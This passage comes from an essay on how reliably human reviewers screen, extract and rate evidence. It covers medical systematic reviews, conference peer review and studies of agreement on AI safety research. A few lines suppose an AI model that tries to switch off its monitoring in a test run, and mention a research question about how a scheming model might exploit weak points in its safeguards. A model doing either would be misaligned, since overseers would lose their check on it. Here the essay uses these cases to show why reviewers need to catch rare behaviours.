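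The effect of experience is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three people, and Waffenschmidt and colleagues added the comparison after the fact. The 58% miss rate came from one reviewer who missed 11 of the 19 studies on one topic, even though that reviewer had a master's degree in public health, over two years of screening experience and a trial run on 50 records. Nobody has explained the result. Experienced reviewers' miss rates also varied. One in the study by Edwards and colleagues missed 1 of 30 trials in one set of records, 1 of 20 in another and 5 of 24 in a third. A low miss rate on one set is therefore only weak evidence that the same reviewer will miss few studies in the next.

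Waffenschmidt and colleagues suspected that vague questions were partly to blame. Two reviewers who screened for three reviews both did best on the one with the narrowest question, which concerned one population, one intervention and one pathogen. The question "Is this output harmful?" is much less specific.

Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, studied routine screening in 25 reviews by an evidence centre in the United States, covering 139,467 records. They compared every abstract decision with the final list of studies and found that 10.76% of the decisions conflicted with it.

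This figure counts abstracts wrongly let through as well as those wrongly rejected, so it is not the share of relevant studies missed. Only about 5.5% of the records ended up in the reviews, and at least one of the two reviewers must have flagged each of those. Wrong rejections can therefore make up at most about a quarter of the errors. The rest were abstracts that looked promising until someone read the full text, and screening is partly meant to let doubtful abstracts through. Like Stoll and colleagues, Wang and colleagues could not count abstracts that both reviewers had wrongly rejected.

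### Independent misses and shared ones

If two reviewers' misses were independent, the share that both miss would be the square of the share that one misses. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, the unrounded miss rate for one reviewer was 13.4%:

expected joint miss rate = 0.134 × 0.134 = 1.8%

The observed rate at which both reviewers missed a relevant study was 2.5%, compared with the 1.8% expected if their misses were independent. When one reviewer missed a relevant study, the other missed it about 19% of the time instead of 13%. This excess is small, and the confidence interval for the joint miss rate, 1.2% to 4.9%, includes 1.8%.

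The false alarms overlapped more clearly. If one flag was enough to keep an abstract, as the published figures suggest, two reviewers making independent errors would have had a joint specificity of 0.792 × 0.792 = 62.7%. The observed figure was well above that, at 68.7% with a confidence interval starting at 66.4%, so some irrelevant abstracts evidently look relevant to almost everybody.

Errors overlap in this way even when reviewers never communicate, because some items are harder than others. Suppose 100 studies are relevant. Ninety have clear abstracts, and each reviewer misses 5% of those. The other ten have abstracts that barely mention the treatment, and each reviewer misses 90% of those.

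| | Clear abstracts missed (of 90) | Obscure abstracts missed (of 10) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| Two reviewers | 0.2 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Three reviewers | 0.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

One reviewer's miss rate is almost the same as in the trial, but two reviewers together now miss about 8% instead of 2%, and a third reviewer barely helps. If p is an item's own chance of being missed, the general rule is:

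joint miss rate = (average of p)² + variance of p

The square gives the right answer only if every item is equally easy to miss. Any variation in difficulty adds to it.

*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case similar to the invented one. Feehan and colleagues tracked 134 eligible publications in a review on an orthopaedic topic. Two people had screened each title and abstract, but they still excluded 11 of the 134, or 8%. If the misses had been independent, each reviewer would have had to miss 29% of the eligible publications to produce that result. The misses happened because the titles and abstracts of those 11 didn't contain the information a reviewer needed, so a third reviewer reading the same abstracts would probably have missed them too. Affengruber and colleagues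 rated the study at high risk of bias, partly because it covered a single convenient case.

Reviewers can also share a limitation. Affengruber and colleagues cite a study in which Busse and colleagues asked English-speaking reviewers to judge full articles in other languages. Pairs of reviewers wrongly excluded 6 of 53 eligible studies.

Larger groups have the same difficulty. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, volunteers screening records on the Cochrane Crowd platform missed 14 of 123 eligible studies. The review team blamed the misses on complicated criteria and a training module with only five practice records. The crowd did better in *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, where it wrongly rejected 4 of 109 studies.

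All these measurements probably understate how often readers miss the same study, because a study that nearly everyone would reject is less likely to be in the answer key.

### Either flags it, or both must flag it

When two reviewers judge the same item, a rule must combine their answers into one decision. Wang and colleagues studied an evidence centre where one flag was enough to send an abstract to the next stage. This rule loses an item only if both reviewers miss it, so sensitivity rises. But it also lets through every false alarm by either reviewer, so specificity falls. Requiring both reviewers to flag an item reverses these effects.

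The figures from the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues show how large the trade-off is. The results for the stricter rule, which requires both reviewers to flag an abstract, are calculated from the other two results as twice the share flagged by a single reviewer minus the share flagged by either. The counts assume 1,000 abstracts, of which 50 are relevant.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant found (of 50) | Irrelevant flagged (of 950) |
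|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 86.6% | 79.2% | 43 | 198 |
| Either flags it | 97.5% | 68.7% | 49 | 297 |
| Both must flag it | 75.7% | 89.7% | 38 | 98 |

With the looser rule, the second reviewer adds about five relevant studies and a hundred irrelevant ones. This is worthwhile when the next step is to read the full text, because the irrelevant studies will be discarded then. With the stricter rule, which counts only studies that both reviewers flag, two reviewers find fewer relevant studies than one would alone. Reporting that the search used "two independent reviewers" will then make it sound more thorough, even though the second reviewer made it less sensitive.

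The rule for combining answers matters even more if the flags are used directly to calculate a published rate. Suppose the 1,000 items were model replies, 50 of them (5%) truly harmful, and the reviewers had the same error rates. The reported share of harmful replies would be 14% if both reviewers had to flag a reply, 24% with one reviewer and 35% if either flag counted. An attack success rate based on two reviewers is hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they combined the answers.

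Adjudication avoids the choice between these extremes but takes more work. In this example, the reviewers would disagree about roughly 210 items, and someone would have to check them all to find the 11 or so that are relevant.

### Estimating what both readers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' lists gives a way to estimate how many items both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later see what share of a new catch carries tags.

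Suppose two reviewers each flag 40 harmful items and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If those 40 are a fair sample of all the harmful items, the second reviewer found half of everything. The second reviewer's own 40 flags must then be half of the total:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 40 × 40 / 20 = 80

The two reviewers each flagged 40 items, and 20 of those were the same, so together they found 60. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 20 = 80, which means both missed about 20. A single reviewer who flagged 40 items would have no comparable way to estimate the total.

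Small overlaps make the simple formula unstable, so many researchers use a corrected version by Chapman. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used it to estimate how many infections two sources of health data had both missed:

estimated total = (found by A + 1)(found by B + 1) / (found by both + 1) − 1

For the example, this gives 79, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 63 to 95. The number that both reviewers missed could therefore be from 3 to 35.

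Edwards and colleagues used the same idea, which they called ascertainment intersection, and reported that pairs of reviewers missed between 0 and 1% of eligible trials. They couldn't have measured this directly against their answer key, because it contained only trials that at least one reviewer had flagged. Counts tabulated by Waffenschmidt and colleagues reproduce the figure. In one set of records, one reviewer found 19 of the 24 known trials, the other found 23, and both found 18. The simple formula gives an estimated total of 19 × 23 / 18 = 24.3, which means the pair missed about 0.3 of a trial. The 0 to 1% figure therefore depends on the assumption that the reviewers' misses were independent.

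That assumption usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose 50 harmful items are blatant and 50 are disguised. Each reviewer catches 70% of the blatant ones and 10% of the disguised ones, so each finds 35 + 5 = 40. Both find about 24.5 of the same blatant items and 0.5 of the same disguised ones, or 25 in all. The formula gives a total of 40 × 40 / 25 = 64. The reviewers have found 55 items between them, so they would conclude that about 9 remain, but 45 actually do.

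The overlap is too large because both reviewers keep finding the same easy items. If c is an item's chance of being caught, and the two reviewers have similar skills, then:

estimated total / true total = (average of c)² / average of c²

This ratio equals 1 if every item is equally easy to catch and is below 1 otherwise. In the extreme case, there are items neither reviewer can detect. For example, adding 500 harmful items in a language neither reads would change none of the three counts, so the estimate would stay the same. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

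The estimate can also be too high. If reviewers specialise, say one in cyberattacks and the other in biology, they will share few finds, which raises the estimate. False alarms raise it too. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct but only half the entries on the other are right, the estimate is double the true total. In the example here, each reviewer flagged 40 transcripts and 20 of the flags were shared, as in the first batch of 1,000 transcripts used earlier to explain kappa. That batch could have contained only 20 harmful transcripts, in which case the estimate of 80 would be four times too high. Reviewers should therefore check every flag before they count the overlap.

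Software engineers have used the method on human reviewers, whom they call inspectors, for longer than any other field. Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 sessions in which inspectors looked for defects in software requirements and designs, though the true number of defects was unknown. Two inspectors provide only three counts, which are just enough to estimate the total and each inspector's skill, but not to test whether some defects are harder to find than others. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) sets a minimum of four inspectors for a suitable estimate. With several inspectors, researchers can use models that let defects differ in difficulty, inspectors differ in skill, or both. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses such models for bugs reported by crowds of testers.

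More data doesn't settle which model is right. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues tried to estimate how many articles a systematic review on blocked bile-duct stents had missed. A model they selected by hand gave 82, and an automated procedure gave 127.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, so far using only synthetic data, and sets out six conditions for its use. Human reviewers of safety findings could use it with almost no extra work if they kept their separate lists. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out, the calculation needs the number of defects found by each inspector alone and by both, and a merged list of findings no longer contains those numbers.

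### Errors in data extraction

There is less evidence on data extraction than on screening, and the word "single" causes confusion. *Comparison of single versus double data extraction* (Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues) used "single extraction" to mean that one person extracted the data and a second person verified them. It compared this with two people extracting independently and then resolving their differences, using 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. Error rates were 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with independent extraction, according to *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

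Li, Saldanha and colleagues repeated the comparison with 26 pairs of extractors and found an even smaller gap. In *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), they report errors in 16% of items with ordinary verification and 15% with independent extraction. They concluded that independent extraction, which took roughly an hour longer per article, may be necessary only for complex items.

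These two trials suggest that checking a colleague's work catches nearly as many extraction errors as redoing it. They don't show that a second person adds little, as is sometimes claimed, because both arms had a second person.

Zhu and colleagues tested people who actually worked alone, in a trial whose final version appeared as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025). About 100 postgraduate students extracted four numbers from each of 20 medical trials: the numbers of patients and adverse events in each of two groups. Working alone, they made at least one error in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others. After 43 pairs of students compared their sheets and discussed the differences, the error rates fell to 45% and 40%.

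That is a large improvement, but the result is still poor. The share of individual numbers that were wrong, rather than of whole trials with errors, fell from 35% to 22%. If the students' errors had been independent, both students would have been wrong about only 12% of the numbers. Even fewer errors should have survived their discussion, because two people who misread a table in different ways write down different numbers and notice the conflict.

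The types of error help to explain this. After the comparison, the share of trials with wrong numbers fell from 52% to 30%, but the share in which a student had assigned the right numbers to the wrong group went from 10% to 13%. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the students had concentrated on whether the numbers were correct and ignored which group they belonged to. The study had no students who only rechecked their own work, so some of the gain may have come from a second look rather than a second person. Professional reviewers might also have made fewer errors to begin with.

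It is less clear that experience helps in data extraction than in screening. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, cite a study by Horton and colleagues in which reviewers with minimal, moderate and substantial experience all made errors in about a quarter of items. But in the student trial, participants with experience made errors in 53% of trials, compared with 68% for those without.

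The review by Mathes and colleagues also seems to contain an error of the kind it studies. Its text gives 21.7% as the "risk difference" between the error rates in the melatonin study, but the rates differed by about three percentage points. The 21.7% is the relative difference, as their table correctly labels it. One reviewer had extracted the data and a second had verified them.

Some disagreements in extraction come mostly from different readings of a definition rather than from carelessness. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained evaluators independently recorded whether articles followed practices such as data sharing, and experts settled their disagreements. The experts corrected about a third of the data-sharing labels they audited, mostly because the evaluators had understood the definition differently.

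### When a miss changes the conclusion

Dual review may not always be worth the effort. Single screening takes about 60% less time, according to Affengruber and colleagues, and a missed study often makes no difference to the result. Two of the evaluations that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected tested this by repeating meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, without the missed studies. Of the seven single screenings they covered, four were by experienced reviewers, and the missed studies had a negligible effect or none. The other three were all by the same less experienced reviewer, and the findings changed substantially. The number of missed studies doesn't fully explain the difference, since losing 2 of 19 studies hardly affected one meta-analysis, while losing 3 of 18 substantially changed another.

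Extraction errors are often harmless in the same sense. Mathes and colleagues describe an audit in which a statistician found errors in half of the Cochrane reviews examined. Every error changed a summary figure, but none changed a review's conclusion. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* tried to reproduce the results of ten reviews. Half of the meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes were not fully replicable, but none of the new results was meaningfully different. Gøtzsche and colleagues, whose study Mathes and colleagues also describe, found more serious errors. They checked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and found an error in at least one of the two in 63% of the meta-analyses. When they recalculated ten of the affected meta-analyses in full, seven had a noticeably wrong pooled result.

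Researchers doing rapid reviews give up some thoroughness to meet a deadline, and they openly accept the risk of relying on one screener. Gartlehner and colleagues thought single screening might be viable for rapid reviews but not for full systematic reviews, and Waffenschmidt and colleagues accepted it if the reviewer is experienced. According to *Rapid, rapid, rapid…how reliable is a single screener?*, even the Cochrane Handbook allows one person to do the initial screening of titles and abstracts, although two must make the final decision on eligibility. Most of the specialists interviewed for *How to develop rapid reviews of diagnostic tests according to experts* would similarly let one person remove "the obvious noise" but found it problematic for one person to extract data or judge a study's quality.

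Missing one trial in a meta-analysis can be harmless because the result is an average. Suppose 20 trials of equal size have an average effect of 0.30, and a reviewer misses one that found 0.60. The average of the other 19 is 0.28, a difference that would rarely change a doctor's decision. Some safety results are averages too. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed and a reviewer overlooks one of the successes, the measured attack success rate is 4.9% instead of 5.0%, which is too small an error to mislead anyone.

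Other safety claims are about whether something happens at all. If a developer reports that a model never tried to switch off its monitoring in 1,000 test runs, but a reviewer missed the one run in which it did, the claim is false even though the reviewer read the other 999 runs correctly. The closest medical parallel is the search for a rare but fatal side effect, where one missed case can matter more than all the trials that found nothing.

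A reviewer is less likely to miss a behaviour entirely if it occurs in several runs. If a reviewer misses 13.4% of such runs at random, the chance of missing three out of three is about 0.2%. But three runs of the same model may well show the behaviour in the same disguised form, and a reviewer who doesn't recognise it in one will probably miss it in all three. A second reader, preferably one with different training, matters most when a behaviour appears only once, because the first reader has no other chance to catch it.

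Medical reviewers also have a way to recover missed items that safety reviewers mostly lack. Feehan and colleagues found all 11 of their wrongly excluded publications by checking the reference lists of the studies they had kept. This works because published trials cite one another. Since transcripts aren't cited, a safety team would need its own method, such as searching the unflagged transcripts for anything that resembles a confirmed case.

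## How far experts agree on whether research is good

After medical reviewers find the relevant studies, they decide how far to trust them. These judgments have no answer key comparable to the list of included studies used to check screening. Research on them has therefore mostly measured whether reviewers agree, and they usually agree less than in screening.

### Rating medical trials for risk of bias

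Reviewers using Cochrane's original risk of bias tool rate a trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear in several domains and then overall. The domains include sequence generation (how the investigators produced the random order for assigning patients to treatments), allocation concealment (whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment) and selective reporting (whether the investigators left out results they had measured).

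*Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review* measured agreement among reviewers in one review of asthma drugs. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared the ratings that separate reviews had given the same physical therapy trials, with up to 74 trials per domain.

| Domain | Within one asthma review (weighted kappa) | Between physical therapy reviews (kappa) |
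|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Blinding | 0.62 | 0.53 for outcome assessors, −0.04 for participants and staff |
| Incomplete data | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Selective reporting | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Other sources of bias | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Reviewers tend to agree more when the answer is a fact that trial reports often state, such as how a computer generated the random order. They agree less when they must judge how much a problem matters, such as whether the patients who dropped out could have changed the result. The negative kappa for blinding participants may just be the prevalence effect. Patients usually know which exercises they are doing, so reviewers probably gave nearly every trial the same rating.

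The overall rating is the one most readers use, and it isn't very reliable. In the asthma review its kappa was 0.41, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.62. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* found much worse agreement, with a kappa of 0.02, when it compared the overall ratings of 108 physical therapy trials in Cochrane reviews with those of outside reviewers who didn't know the Cochrane ratings.

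| Overall risk of bias | Cochrane review authors | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 3 |
| Unclear | 33 | 74 |
| High | 66 | 31 |

With these totals, a kappa of 0.02 means the two groups gave the same rating to about 40% of the trials, when chance alone would produce 39%. For 45 trials, the Cochrane authors chose "high" and the outside reviewers chose "unclear". This may be because some reviewers treat a missing detail as a fault and others as missing information. Anyone reading a model card that omits its test conditions has to make the same choice.

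Separate teams sometimes agree more closely than this. In the comparison between physical therapy reviews, a summary score across the domains had an ICC of 0.71. An ICC and a kappa aren't directly comparable, but the gap also exists because disputes over single domains partly cancel out in a summary score, while one disputed domain can be enough to change an overall label.

Written rules and training probably help reviewers agree, though the evidence is indirect. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, the plan for a trial of rater training, lists earlier kappas ranging from 0.13 for selective reporting to 0.74 for sequence generation. Its team had found mostly higher values when comparing its own ratings with Cochrane reviewers' ratings. The team suspected this was because it had written specific decision rules for each domain beforehand and trained its raters intensively.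 But the sets of ratings also covered different trials, so the comparison can't show how much the rules or the training contributed.

All these kappas are for the original tool. Cochrane's revised version, RoB 2, adds signalling questions, which reviewers answer before they rate a domain. *Risk of bias and reporting completeness of randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of burn care trials, set out to check whether the new guidance had improved reliability. Six reviewers would share 30 trials so that three people rated each trial and every pair of reviewers had six trials in common. This design measures agreement across a team without everyone having to rate every trial, though six shared trials provide very little information about any one pair.

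### Two committees for the same papers

Conference reviewers judge a broader question, whether a paper is good enough to publish. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how repeatable its decisions are. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 test, in which the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random. Each paper had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews.

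The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two years.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
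| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If both committees had accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.34. Positive agreement was 49% and negative agreement 85%, so a second committee would usually have rejected a paper that the first rejected, but would have accepted only about half of the papers that the first accepted.

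The two committees agreed even less on which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. It is hard to agree on a category that covers few items, as with rare harmful transcripts.

The 23% disagreement rate depends on how one counts. It includes, as agreements, 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and without them the rate rises to 27%. Area chairs had marked many of the disputed papers as borderline, and if borderline decisions count as consistent with a neighbouring one, disagreement falls to 16%. Borderline papers don't explain all the disagreement, because on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite decisions.

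Discussion within the committees barely helped. After the first reviews, authors replied and reviewers talked to each other and could change their scores. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before this and 0.586 after it. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives a rough reliability for a single reviewer, where R is the reliability of an average of k reviewers:

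reliability of one reviewer = R / [k − (k − 1)R]

If each average came from three reviewers, the reliability of a single reviewer's score would be 0.575 / (3 − 2 × 0.575) = 0.31. That score would then depend less on the paper than on the reviewer and chance.

The conference also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and about a third of the time, co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better. They presumably knew the papers well, so at least some of the disagreement must come from differences in what people value in research rather than from careless reading.

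### Ten researchers and 135 safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on AI safety research in particular. The aim was to test whether AI models can judge research proposals, which required human judgements for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all. One question asked what research could help anticipate how a scheming model might attack weak points in the safeguards around it.

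Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them rated each proposal, at first alone. They gave an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant typical output from a language model and 5 meant comparable to a full-time safety researcher's proposal. They also rated their confidence in each answer as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

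When a researcher scored one proposal above another, Baig and colleagues checked how often the two researchers in the other pair had the same preference at the same stage. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123 comparisons) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
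| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| Any | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all judgements before discussion and the second covers only strong-confidence judgements after it. When all judgements are counted both times, agreement went from 53% to 49%, a change well within chance. Fewer than one in five comparisons after discussion came from a strong-confidence judgement, and the rest showed no sign of agreement beyond chance.

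People who talk usually move closer together, and the two members of each pair may well have done so, but the study compared each researcher with people from the other pair. If one pair agrees that the most original proposal is best and the other agrees on the most practical, the pairs still disagree with each other. Comparing across pairs is the better test because it shows whether a conclusion would hold with different reviewers.

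Even the 68% is uncertain. If the 65 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%, but they aren't fully independent because the same proposals and people recur. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose for all seven researchers who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion. But their breakdown by researcher covers 58 comparisons, and 30 of those came from one researcher, whose agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six had between two and eight comparisons each, too few to show much. Three more researchers had none, so filtering for confidence selects confident people as well as clear cases.

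Baig and colleagues also tested whether discussion did more than averaging would. They averaged each strong-confidence score from before the discussion with the partner's score, and agreement was 57%, about the same as without averaging. They concluded that talking had added something new. That is plausible, but each figure is based on only 44 to 70 comparisons, so the gap between 57% and the 68% agreement after discussion could be due to chance.

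A large difference in scores was a better predictor of agreement. When a strong-confidence researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart, agreement on proposals for the same question rose from 68% to 83%, though this left only 19 comparisons. Agreement on proposals for different questions rose from 64% to 79%, based on far more comparisons.

The final benchmark uses both filters and has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, with no proposal in more than ten pairs. Often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took one outside score at random for each proposal and compared the two. These comparisons matched the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. A stricter check, using only pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% applies to pairs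 that the filters had selected for being clear, so it should not be quoted as the rate at which safety researchers agree about proposals in general.

Agreement can understate how often each person is right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

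If two researchers independently judge which of two proposals is better, and each is equally likely to be right, 53% agreement implies that each is right 62% of the time, and 77% agreement implies 87%. Even with the poor initial agreement, then, each researcher would have some skill, and a vote among many would usually pick the better proposal. However, the calculation makes no sense if researchers want different things from research, because then there may be no better proposal.

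### What the researchers disagreed about

The recorded discussions give some idea of which it is. Claude Fable 5 summarised 129 disagreements from the transcripts, listed causes and assigned each disagreement a main one. The percentages are rough because they come from one model's classification of its own summaries. The last column is an interpretation and does not come from the study.

| Main cause | Share | Could a second reader fix it? |
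|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Yes, if the second reader knows it |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | No, but a clearer proposal would |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | No, but a clearer question might |
| They had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | No |
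| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | No |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

In about a quarter of the disagreements, one person was wrong about something checkable and would probably have admitted it once somebody pointed to the right paragraph or paper. Another 44% were differences of view. In one case, a researcher ranked a proposal first because it was a simple, basic step that others could build on, but the partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. By the end, the first researcher had given both proposals the same score but still put the simple one slightly ahead, and the partner still preferred the other.

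The two kinds of disagreement aren't equally easy to resolve. If researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, somebody can run an experiment, but experiments can't settle how much weight to give novelty relative to tractability. Adding more reviewers will show how opinion is spread on such a question and make their average score more stable, but the average will still depend on who was asked.

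Time pressure probably explains some of the researchers' disagreement, but not all of it. They had 90 minutes to rate fifteen proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them, or six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal. More time would surely reduce misreadings, and it might let people look up earlier work. In a side study by Baig and colleagues, researchers compared model-written proposals with human-written ones, without giving confidence ratings or discussing them, and agreed only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that good feedback on that task would have needed more time as well as discussion. But NeurIPS reviewers have far longer than six minutes, and each committee still rejected half of the papers that the other had accepted.

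It is also unclear how well the method would work a second time. Four of the ten researchers rated proposals for another 24 questions produced by a slightly different process, and they agreed much less. Baig and colleagues took this as a sign of lower-quality data and left it out of the benchmark. They may be right, but the study was measuring agreement, so excluding a batch because agreement was low makes the remaining figures look better.

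### AI models on the same benchmark

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models and counted how often each model preferred the same proposal as the researcher. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. The lowest score was 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so even the best result is only narrowly above chance. Fable 5 scored 48% when set to reason briefly and 60% at its highest reasoning setting.

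Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, both near chance, although Baig and colleagues describe them as leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' errors arose because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on that. When shown the questions, Fable 5 matched the researcher on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Hiding the shared question raised the scores of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

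The comparison with the human figure of 77% isn't quite fair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals before giving their final scores, while each model worked alone. Researchers who had also worked alone agreed with each other only 53% of the time, although that figure covers all pairs, not just the clear ones in the benchmark.

A low score also doesn't prove that a model has poor judgement, because the benchmark measures how well it predicts the preferences of a few people. When Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals in each pair, the models' ratings of novelty correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but their ratings of importance hardly did (0.07 to 0.23). The models may be bad at recognising important work, or these researchers may have liked novelty more than most. The benchmark may also over-represent one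 person's tastes, since a researcher who is confident about many proposals contributes many pairs.

Models do much better when research has a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. The best human attempts used 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 did to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, and Opus 5.5 was not among the 19 models in the TASTE paper. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty in TASTE comes from the lack of an answer that anyone can check.

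### Rating arguments

Experts agree more when they judge something smaller. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and similar topics. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the text and how strongly it undermined that target, and then gave it an overall score. The researchers' idea was that people who can't agree on whether a philosophical position is true may still agree on whether an objection to it is good.

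One text in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since that premise only reports a belief. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, which objects that the second premise is the moral one because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

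Most cases are less clear. Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of scores as a weighted average of the gaps between them, with the overall score counting for half. Identical ratings have a distance of 0. Cooper rated almost the whole dataset, and three colleagues each rated between 103 and 209 of the same critiques. Their ratings were at distances of 0.14 to 0.16 from Cooper's first ratings. For GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, the distance was about 0.21. These distances can't be converted into the percentages in TASTE.

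The dataset also includes a much more thorough test of discussion. Four people rated 52 critiques independently, and two others rated some of them. The group then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, and more time in writing, discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a score only for a reason to do with the argument, never just because others disagreed. Raters' scores were 0.08 to 0.13 from the group's final average before the discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 from it afterwards. Only three large disagreements remained, one each about what a text meant, how compelling a thought experiment was, and whether the text had already allowed for the objection.

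People with opposite views on a critique's conclusion sometimes agreed closely on how strong the critique was, which supports the idea behind the dataset. Large initial disagreements most often arose because raters read the text or the critique differently, or had different ideas of how much detail a refutation needs. As in TASTE, simple mistakes also caused some disagreements. Some raters misjudged the proportion of correct claims in a critique because they had estimated it by eye. Raters usually settled those disputes easily.

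The two studies measured different kinds of agreement, so they don't show that long discussions work and short ones don't. Everyone in Cooper and colleagues' test took part in the same discussion, so the final figures show that people who had talked for hours agreed with each other. TASTE compared people who had not talked to each other. Nobody has had a second group score the 52 critiques to see whether the results would be similar. The raters also included the people who built the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

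Before the discussion in the test, Cooper went back over most of the 52 ratings, with the verdicts of AI judges available for comparison. Cooper's distance from the group's final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, and Cooper thought the second look had helped much more than the AI verdicts. Part of the fall occurred because the average includes Cooper's own final ratings. Even so, the result suggests that a lone reviewer can catch some errors by returning to the material later.

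### Agreement on finished findings

Disagreement over a finished safety result would probably have a different mix of causes from disagreement over a proposal or a short argument. A proposal has no results to check, and a reader can assess a short argument without data. With a finished result, reviewers would have less reason to argue about whether a technique works in the setting where someone has tested it, though they could still dispute whether the result holds for other models. They would also have more chances to make mistakes, because a finding comes with code, data and statistics that they can misread or fail to check.

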